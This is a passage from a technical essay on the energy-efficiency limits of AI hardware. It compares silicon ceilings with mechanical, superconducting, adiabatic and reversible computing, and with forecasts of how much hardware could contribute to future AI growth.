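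The mechanical design would still be far more efficient than silicon at the same work. A simple silicon processor with a million gates, all at silicon's efficiency ceiling, would perform about 7 × 10^12 instructions per joule, 1/2,400 of the mechanical benchmark. For AI arithmetic, a mechanical copy of the ideal silicon chip would have about 3,000 interlocks for each FP4 operation it performs per cycle. It would perform almost 6 × 10^18 operations per joule, 1,200 times the silicon ceiling.

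If friction makes the mechanical losses 50 to 100 times what Drexler calculated, his processor would perform 2 to 3 × 10^14 instructions per joule, and silicon's FP4 ceiling would be about 20 times that figure. A mechanical chip built for 4-bit arithmetic would still be more efficient than ideal silicon, but only by a factor of about 12 to 24.

### Other estimates of the limit

In 2004, DeBenedictis calculated how much energy logic needs for a supercomputer to run without a thermal error. A machine that performs 10^20 operations per second for ten years, with 20,000 gate operations in each 64-bit FLOP, performs about 7 × 10^32 gate operations. He estimated that at 100 kT per gate operation, each one has a 10^-45 chance of error. A FLOP then takes 2 million kT, which allows 1.2 × 10^14 64-bit operations per joule. By the square rule, that is equivalent to 3 × 10^16 FP4 operations per joule.

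His figure is higher than Ho and colleagues' mainly because it leaves out the energy used by wires. It also assumes simpler arithmetic circuits, since 20,000 gate operations for 64 bits scale down to only 78 for 4 bits.

Frank based his estimate on the number of electrons in a logic signal, which in 2005 was about 10,000, each with an energy of roughly 1 electronvolt (40 kT). At that level, an ideal chip would perform about 10^10 64-bit operations per joule. Cutting the number of electrons to 100 would multiply this by 100, and using a single electron would multiply it by 100 again, though he thought the second step would probably mean abandoning conventional transistors. At the pace of progress then, he expected chips to exhaust the first gain by about 2015 and the second by about 2025.

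Ten years after his first estimate, DeBenedictis was much less optimistic about what the industry would achieve. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), he said a logic operation used about 50,000 kT, 75 to 90 per cent of it in the wires. He expected a plateau near 10,000 kT within ten years, and guessed that a new approach might lower the figure to 2,000 kT by 2030. Rubin's gates, at about 14,000 kT, are close to the plateau he predicted.

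The table converts these estimates to FP4. The 2014 estimate assumes that a chip needs as many gate operations per result as Rubin does. The last row applies the roadmap's 2037 gate pitch and voltage to Rubin, as if all of Rubin's energy went into wires.

| Estimate | Main assumption | FP4 operations per joule | Multiple of Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBenedictis, 2004 | 100 kT per gate, no wires | 3 × 10^16 | 2,000 |
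| Frank, one electron | 40 kT per gate | 2.6 × 10^16 | 1,700 |
| Ho and colleagues | thermal noise and wires | 4.7 × 10^15 | 310 |
| Frank, 100 electrons | conventional transistors | 2.6 × 10^14 | 17 |
| DeBenedictis, for 2030 | 2,000 kT per gate, with wires | 1.1 × 10^14 | 7 |
| IEEE roadmap, for 2037 | 0.6 V, 38 nm gate pitch | 2.6 × 10^13 | 1.7 |

The high estimates are based on what thermal noise permits, while the low ones are based on what engineers expect to build. Ho and colleagues' estimate falls in between because it includes wires but allows voltages and dimensions that no manufacturer has planned for.

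The older forecasts for actual transistors were too optimistic. The industry roadmap that DeBenedictis used in 2004 projected a switching energy of 2 attojoules for a small transistor by 2016. As of 2026, the simulated figure is 30 to 50 attojoules, although part of the difference may come from different assumptions about transistor size.

Later papers have mostly reused the 2023 estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, rounds the ceiling to 5 × 10^15 and gives a range of 1.6 × 10^14 to 10^17. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the same factor of 200 for current technology, then adds a much higher limit for any computer that erases bits. If an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits, the Landauer limit allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. That is 2 million times Rubin's FP4 efficiency, but the calculation leaves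 out wires and the energy needed for reliability.

By contrast, *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the CMOS floor at around 100 femtojoules per operation and cites Ho and colleagues among its sources. Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling corresponds to 0.2 femtojoules per operation at FP4 and 3.4 at FP16. Rubin's FP4 operations already take 66 femtojoules, less than the 2026 paper's floor. A floor of 100 femtojoules would be about right for 64-bit arithmetic, for which the square rule gives 54.

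### How long the headroom would last

If efficiency grows by a fixed percentage each year, the headroom lasts for

years = ln(headroom) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth).

AI supercomputers have become 34 per cent more efficient each year, according to Pilz and colleagues, and leading AI chips have improved by 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI.

| Case, starting from Rubin | Headroom | Years at 34% | Years at 40% |
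|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 170 | 18 | 15 |
| FP4 | 310 | 20 | 17 |
| FP4, transistors need 100 electrons | 50 | 13 | 12 |
| FP4, ceiling one standard deviation lower | 62 | 14 | 12 |
| FP4, ceiling one standard deviation higher | 1,550 | 25 | 22 |

At these rates, chips would reach the central ceiling between about 2041 and 2046. A ceiling five times higher would delay this by only about five years.

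The US Department of Energy is aiming for almost the same pace. At IEEE SusTech (2024), it presented a goal of making microelectronics a thousand times more energy-efficient over two decades, or 41 per cent a year. A thousand times Rubin's efficiency would be three times the central ceiling for FP4. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* argues that better digital switches alone cannot meet the department's targets, because even a lean digital multiply-add involves thousands of switching events.

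Chips may not keep improving at these rates for long. Both trends are for 16-bit arithmetic, and between the H100 and Rubin, NVIDIA's FP16 efficiency rose by only about 5 per cent a year. Narrower formats and more complex instructions produced most of the earlier gains but can add little more.

The transistors and wires themselves are improving far more slowly. In 2020, IRDS forecast that switching energy would fall by only about 11 per cent per generation up to 2034, compared with the industry's target of more than 30 per cent. Over five generations, this would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.8. Better transistors and wires would have to supply a factor of 40, which would take about 90 years at that rate, with one generation every 2.8 years. In *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, Hiramoto and Wakabayashi used the roadmap's 2024 edition and also found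 that gains in speed and energy have slowed, because of physical limits and unwanted resistance and capacitance.

Prices also discourage chip makers from using the lowest voltages. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If an H100 could run on a fifth of the energy per operation at a twelfth of the speed, as NVIDIA's experimental low-voltage chip roughly does, a buyer would need about eleven more chips to do the same work, spending about $330,000 to save $2,400 on electricity. Until chips become much cheaper relative to electricity, most buyers will prefer a fast chip to one that runs near the limit of energy efficiency.

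## Gains beyond conventional silicon

The ceiling of about 5 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule applies only to chips that turn the energy of every signal into heat. A computer, with or without moving parts, could exceed this ceiling if it returned most of that energy to its power supply. It would have to run more slowly, and to get the full benefit it would have to avoid erasing bits.

### Why reversible steps escape the Landauer limit

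Erasing a bit releases heat because it merges two possible states of the machine into one. A reversible step keeps every possible state distinct, so the second law sets no minimum heat for it. In a Fredkin gate, for example, one input decides whether the other two swap places. Each of the eight input patterns leads to a different output pattern, and a second pass through the gate restores the original.

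A machine can reset a bit with no minimum energy loss if it still holds the data from which it computed that bit, as rod logic does when it withdraws its rods in reverse order. Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, attribute the Landauer loss to destroying the correlation between a bit and its source data.

Real machines lose energy even in reversible steps. In the early 1980s Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls, which would lose no energy. Charles Bennett then found that gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the balls' paths within about a hundred collisions.

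*A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) proves that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings produces heat per operation at least proportional to its speed. The contact introduces random errors, and correcting them produces heat. An isolated quantum device could do better, with losses that fall exponentially as it slows, but *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) notes that with thermal contact, losses again fall only in proportion to speed.

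### Trading speed for energy

Electronic circuits can make this trade through adiabatic switching, which charges a wire gradually instead of connecting it straight to the full supply voltage. If the supply voltage rises steadily over a time T, a wire of capacitance C draws a steady current of CV/T. Flowing through a resistance R for a time T, that current loses

E = (CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV².

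Doubling the time over which the voltage is ramped halves the energy lost in charging a wire, just as moving a logic rod more slowly reduces its drag loss in proportion. A micrometre of chip wire charged through a 10,000-ohm transistor has an RC time constant of 2 picoseconds. Charging it to 0.7 volts with a 200-picosecond ramp loses 10^-18 joules, a fiftieth of what the same wire loses in ordinary switching. A ramp ten times longer loses a tenth of that energy.

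Slower machines need more hardware for the same output. Suppose 1,000 processors run at 1 gigahertz and lose 100 watts in total. At 100 megahertz, each processor does a tenth as many operations and loses a tenth as much energy on each, so its power loss falls from 0.1 watts to 0.001. Matching the original output then takes 10,000 processors, which lose 10 watts in total.

Whether that saves money depends on the prices of hardware and electricity. If the original hardware costs H and its lifetime electricity costs P, slowing it n times and buying n times as much costs nH + P/n. The cheapest choice is n = √(P/H), so running ten times slower is best only if electricity at full speed costs 100 times as much as the hardware. For an H100, electricity costs about a tenth as much as the hardware, so hardware would have to become 1,000 times cheaper relative to electricity. *Relativized Separation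 of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) describes nanomechanical assembly or molecular self-assembly as a possible route to such prices, if they keep lowering the cost per device after the energy per bit has stopped falling.

Cheap hardware would also allow larger reversible machines. Under Earley's scaling laws, an ordinary spherical computer made 100 times as wide becomes at most 10,000 times as fast overall, because its heat has to leave through the surface. A reversible one could become 100,000 times as fast, although each part would run at a tenth of its former speed.

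### Link logic

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2019) describes link logic, the mechanical design with the lowest projected losses. Link logic is made from stiff bars and pivots. Its basic unit, a lock, consists of two frames that can lean to one side, joined by a bar. When one frame leans, the bar changes angle and jams the other, so only one can move at a time. A second unit, the balance, is a bar pushed at its centre. If a lock holds one end still, the other end moves. Together, locks and balances can form memory and any logic gate, including a Fredkin gate.

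The design has no sliding parts. In a molecular version, the pivots would be single chemical bonds. Merkle and colleagues simulated such a joint and estimated that it would lose 2.4 × 10^-27 joules to friction per movement at 100 megahertz. A whole lock has several joints and would lose about ten times as much, or six millionths of kT. The group simulated the joint in isolation and warns that attached bars and neighbouring joints could change the friction.

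The group's earlier study, Report No. 46 of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (2016), gives an efficiency of 10^21 FLOP per joule, or 10^-21 joules per FLOP. That would be enough energy for the friction of about 42,000 lock operations. This is a reasonable number for 64-bit arithmetic, about twice the 20,000 gate operations that DeBenedictis assumed. But 10^-21 joules is a third of the Landauer limit, so the machine could erase at most one bit for every three FLOPs, even with no other energy losses.

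Friction in the joints is also unlikely to be the largest loss. The lock the group modelled has 120,695 atoms and measures about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, nearly 400 times the volume of a rod-logic interlock. The group cautiously assumed that half of the lock's mass swings 10 nanometres to either side at 100 megahertz. At that rate the moving parts reach 6.3 metres per second and carry 1.8 × 10^-20 joules of kinetic energy, or about 4 kT. The clock drive must recover this energy every cycle, and it is over 700,000 times the friction loss.

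*Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* offers the vibrating cantilever of an atomic force microscope as a rough guide to how much energy springs lose. In a very good vacuum at 10 to 100 megahertz, the cantilever loses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its energy per radian of its swing. If a lock's springs matched the lower figure, the lock would lose 1.1 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, about 460 times its joint friction. The efficiency would drop from 10^21 to about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per joule. The loss per lock would still be only 0.003 kT, the same as Drexler calculated for an interlock running ten times faster.

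### How close the losses are to Planck's constant

When friction is proportional to speed, the energy an operation loses multiplied by the time it takes is constant. Merkle and colleagues calculate that this product is about 10^-34 joule-seconds for a logic operation, which is close to the reduced Planck constant, ħ (1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds).

Despite that coincidence, the design is far from the quantum limit set by the uncertainty relation ΔE × Δt ≥ ħ. The moving parts of a lock carry 1.8 × 10^-20 joules for the 5 nanoseconds of a stroke, and the product of that energy and time is nearly a million times ħ. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) argues from the same relation that computing with zero energy is impossible, but the relation concerns the energy a system needs to change quickly, and the system need not turn that energy into heat.

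Physicists have not settled whether nature sets some other minimum loss at a given speed, and Frank and Shukla list the question as a problem for future research. Earley's bound depends on a machine's temperature and size, so it does not show that ħ sets the minimum. The stronger reason for doubt is that the friction figure comes from simulations that treat atoms as classical objects, although quantum effects could matter for losses this small.

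### Superconducting logic

Experiments with superconductors have reached losses of this size without moving parts. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov, 2025) describes a circuit whose bits are vortices, tiny whirls of current that each carry one quantum of magnetic flux. A small current pushes the vortices around a ring of 256 Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between two pieces of superconductor. The researchers used that current and the voltage it produced to calculate the loss.

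At 4.2 kelvin, moving a bit past one junction used less than kT ln 2 of energy as long as a trip around the ring took at least 0.7 nanoseconds. At that speed, a vortex passes a junction every 2.7 picoseconds and loses 4.0 × 10^-23 joules each time. Multiplying the energy by the time gives 1.1 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, again very close to ħ. The result would be a few times higher using the full time a junction takes to switch, because a vortex is several junctions wide.

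| Device | Energy × time (joule-seconds) | Multiple of ħ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link-logic lock | 10^-34 | 1 | calculated, 300 K |
| Superconducting register, one step | 1.1 × 10^-34 | 1 | measured, 4.2 K |
| Rod-logic interlock, gate losses | 1.3 × 10^-33 | 12 | calculated, 300 K |
| Superconducting logic cell | 2 × 10^-30 | 19,000 | measured, 4 K |
| Adiabatic charging of 1 µm of chip wire | 2 × 10^-28 | 2 million | calculated, 300 K |

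The register moves bits but performs no logic. Tolpygo and colleagues also built a ring that included nSQUIDs, which are paired junctions designed for reversible logic. Each shift in this ring used about 16 times the Landauer limit. They attribute the extra loss to uneven vortex motion and to unexpected energy barriers where the two kinds of circuit meet.

The logic cell in the table is an adiabatic quantum flux parametron, a descendant of Likharev's parametric quantron. According to *Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage* (2018), one such cell lost 10^-20 joules per switch with a 5-gigahertz clock. Herr (2025), *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic*, models an improved design that copies each gate's inputs and then erases the copies in a special gate that loses only kT ln 2 per erasure. With realistic manufacturing flaws, the loss rises to about seven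 times that. Herr also cites a microprocessor by Ayala and colleagues whose devices use 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per operation.

All of this heat has to be pumped from about 4 kelvin to room temperature. Even an ideal refrigerator uses 70 joules of work to remove each joule at 4.2 kelvin, so each joule dissipated there takes 71 joules in total. This exactly cancels the advantage of a lower Landauer limit, since kT ln 2 is 71 times smaller at 4.2 kelvin than at 300. The last two columns of the table assume a refrigerator with a quarter of the ideal efficiency.

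| Operation | Joules lost in the cold | Joules including refrigeration | Improvement on a gate in Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting a bit past one junction | 4.0 × 10^-23 | 1.1 × 10^-20 | 5,000 |
| Microprocessor device | 1.4 × 10^-21 | 4.0 × 10^-19 | 150 |
| Logic cell at 5 GHz | 10^-20 | 2.8 × 10^-18 | 20 |

A useful gate needs several such devices, so the gain per gate operation would be smaller. Superconducting circuits are also bulky. One section of the shift register covers at least 200 square micrometres, enough room for 40,000 of Rubin's transistors. Herr estimates that his design would perform about a thousandth as many operations per second per unit of area as ordinary superconducting logic, and thinks it would be most useful for controlling quantum computers.

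### Adiabatic transistors

Ordinary transistors can recover energy at room temperature, but designers first have to overcome several losses. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026) describes a software tool that converts ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones. The power supply becomes a "power clock" whose voltage ramps up and down, and charge flows back into it on each downward ramp.

The charge can flow back only along a path that the circuit's data keep open. If a gate has erased the data, the path closes and the stored energy turns into heat all at once, as in an ordinary chip. Erasing a bit in adiabatic CMOS thus uses the full energy of a switching event, which is thousands of times the Landauer limit or more. Reversible logic is therefore useful to chip designers even when their circuits use far more energy than kT per operation.

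Adiabatic logic also charges and drains every signal in every cycle, whether or not its value has changed. In an ordinary chip, only about a tenth of the circuitry switches in each cycle. An adiabatic wire that changes voltage twice per cycle must therefore lose 20 times less energy per change to match an ordinary wire. The table applies this correction to the micrometre of wire described above. It assumes four ramps per clock cycle, a perfect power clock and the least leaky transistors that Ho and colleagues cite.

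| Ramp time | Clock rate | Reduction in loss per voltage change | Net gain per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 picoseconds | 1.25 GHz | 50 | 2.5 |
| 2 nanoseconds | 125 MHz | 500 | 25 |
| 40 nanoseconds | 6 MHz | 5,000 | 250 |
| 400 nanoseconds | 0.6 MHz | 970 | 50 |

The gain peaks at a ramp time of about 40 nanoseconds, because a slower clock gives the transistors more time to leak. A 250-fold gain is close to the 310-fold gap between Rubin and silicon's ordinary ceiling, but the clock would be about 400 times slower than Rubin's. The minimum loss is proportional to the square root of the leakage, so reducing that loss tenfold requires transistors that leak 100 times less. With the older, leakier transistors described earlier, the best possible net gain is only about 10 per cent.

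Charging every signal is less of a disadvantage in circuits that stay busy. Thornton expects adiabatic logic to suit repetitive work, such as the arithmetic in AI accelerators, with conventional circuits handling control. Better design software has helped only modestly so far. The tool's optional optimisation steps cut median energy by 9 per cent on test circuits that were not used to develop it.

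The power clock is the other major obstacle. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips, most of them with off-chip inductors to store the returned energy. It adds that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into the original one, and that energy is saved only when the supply recycles it. A supply that wastes a tenth of the energy it circulates therefore limits the system to a tenfold gain, however efficient the logic is.

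Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes how Vaire Computing, a British start-up, put the power supply on the chip itself. The test chip, Ice River, uses a 22-nanometre process and handles data at 500 megahertz. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, where anything above 1 is a net saving.

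If the factor compares the energy used without recovery to the energy used with it, the adder saved 29 per cent and the capacitors 44 per cent. The adder's saving is close to the figure of around 30 per cent in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. Both savings are smaller than the company's early claim, which Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune, that its components could halve the electricity used for many computations.

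Leading AI chips improve by a factor of 1.4 in about a year without recovering any energy, so the adder's result matters mainly because it shows that the whole system can save energy at a practical speed. Earley, who is also Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the team had concentrated on the power supply and kept the logic simple. Vaire's second chip is meant to compete on performance, power and area. FirstPrinciples reports plans for a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028 and theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. The 4,000-fold figure is close to the best reduction per voltage change in the table, before the penalty for charging every signal.

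### The price of keeping every bit

A program that never erases anything soon fills its memory with intermediate results. Rod logic clears them by copying out the answer and then running the program backwards, which roughly doubles the number of steps. The program still has to store every intermediate result until it starts running backwards.

A program can save memory by doing more work. Suppose it has 1,024 stages, each computing a new state from the last. Running forwards and then backwards takes 2,047 stages of work and room for 1,024 saved states. The program can instead run two stages, keep the second state and reverse the first stage to clear the state between them, which takes three stages of work to advance by two. Each pair can then be treated as one longer stage and paired again in the same way. Ten levels of pairing complete the program with only 11 saved states, but take 3^10,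 or 59,049, stages of work, 58 times as many as an ordinary computer needs.

Avoiding erasures takes extra steps, and if each step loses a fixed amount of energy, those steps could cancel the saving from fewer erasures. The usual solution is to allow some erasures. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* shows that a program can get closer to the minimum number of erasures by running for more steps, and that this would be true even if adiabatic switching took no extra time.

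Neural networks are a favourable case because the machine can undo their main operation, which multiplies a weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. The machine keeps the weight and the input, so it can subtract the product again. If it adds 4,096 products exactly and eventually erases a 16-bit result, it has performed 8,192 operations and erased one bit for every 512 operations. Rounding after each addition would lose more bits.

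Reversible circuits also need more elaborate clocks. In *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, a single molecular NAND gate made no errors in 120,000 simulated runs at room temperature. But chains of two and three directly joined gates gave wrong answers 4.6 and 12.9 per cent of the time, because the linked parts were too flexible and signals arrived too late. The researchers built a working half-adder by boosting each gate's signal in turn, but every level of logic then needed its own clock signal.

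### Hardware gains in forecasts of AI growth

Forecasts of how much hardware will contribute to AI progress differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because they assume different technologies. Forethought starts from about 10^13 FLOP per joule and estimates roughly two more orders of magnitude of efficiency gains for ordinary chips, or about six in total if technology approaches the Landauer limit.

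| Estimate | Gain or efficiency | Technology assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 50 to 1,000 times | ordinary CMOS |
| Forethought, current chips | about 2 orders of magnitude | ordinary CMOS |
| Forethought, Landauer limit | about 6 orders of magnitude | 8-bit arithmetic that erases 10 bits per operation, with no other losses |
| FirstPrinciples | up to 4,000 times | reversible chips compared with irreversible ones |
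| Merkle and colleagues, 2016 | 10^21 FLOP per joule | molecular link logic with almost no erasure |

In Forethought's scenario where AI improves both software and chip technology, software contributes about 12 orders of magnitude and chips about 6, for a total of 18. If chips were limited to ordinary CMOS, the total would be 14.

Forethought treats an efficiency gain of six orders of magnitude as the limit for computers that erase bits, and mentions reversible computing only as a way to go beyond it. But a computer would need energy recovery even to reach that limit. An ordinary transistor must use at least 40 to 100 kT to keep a signal reliable, plus more for the wire, so only a circuit that recovers the signal's energy could lose as little as kT ln 2 per erased bit. The technologies in Forethought's middle estimate are therefore nearly as far from production as reversible computing.

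That estimate may also be too low as a physical limit for neural networks. If they erased one bit per 512 operations instead of 10 bits per operation, the Landauer limit would allow about 2 × 10^23 operations per joule, 5,000 times Forethought's figure.

Forethought measures chip progress in FLOP per joule and multiplies it by the growth in energy available for AI, which could add up to five more orders of magnitude from sources on Earth. This method works for ordinary chips, which have become faster and more efficient together. But if a 10,000-fold efficiency gain came entirely from slower operation, the same output would require 10,000 times as much hardware on the same technology, so chip manufacturing capacity could run short long before electricity did.
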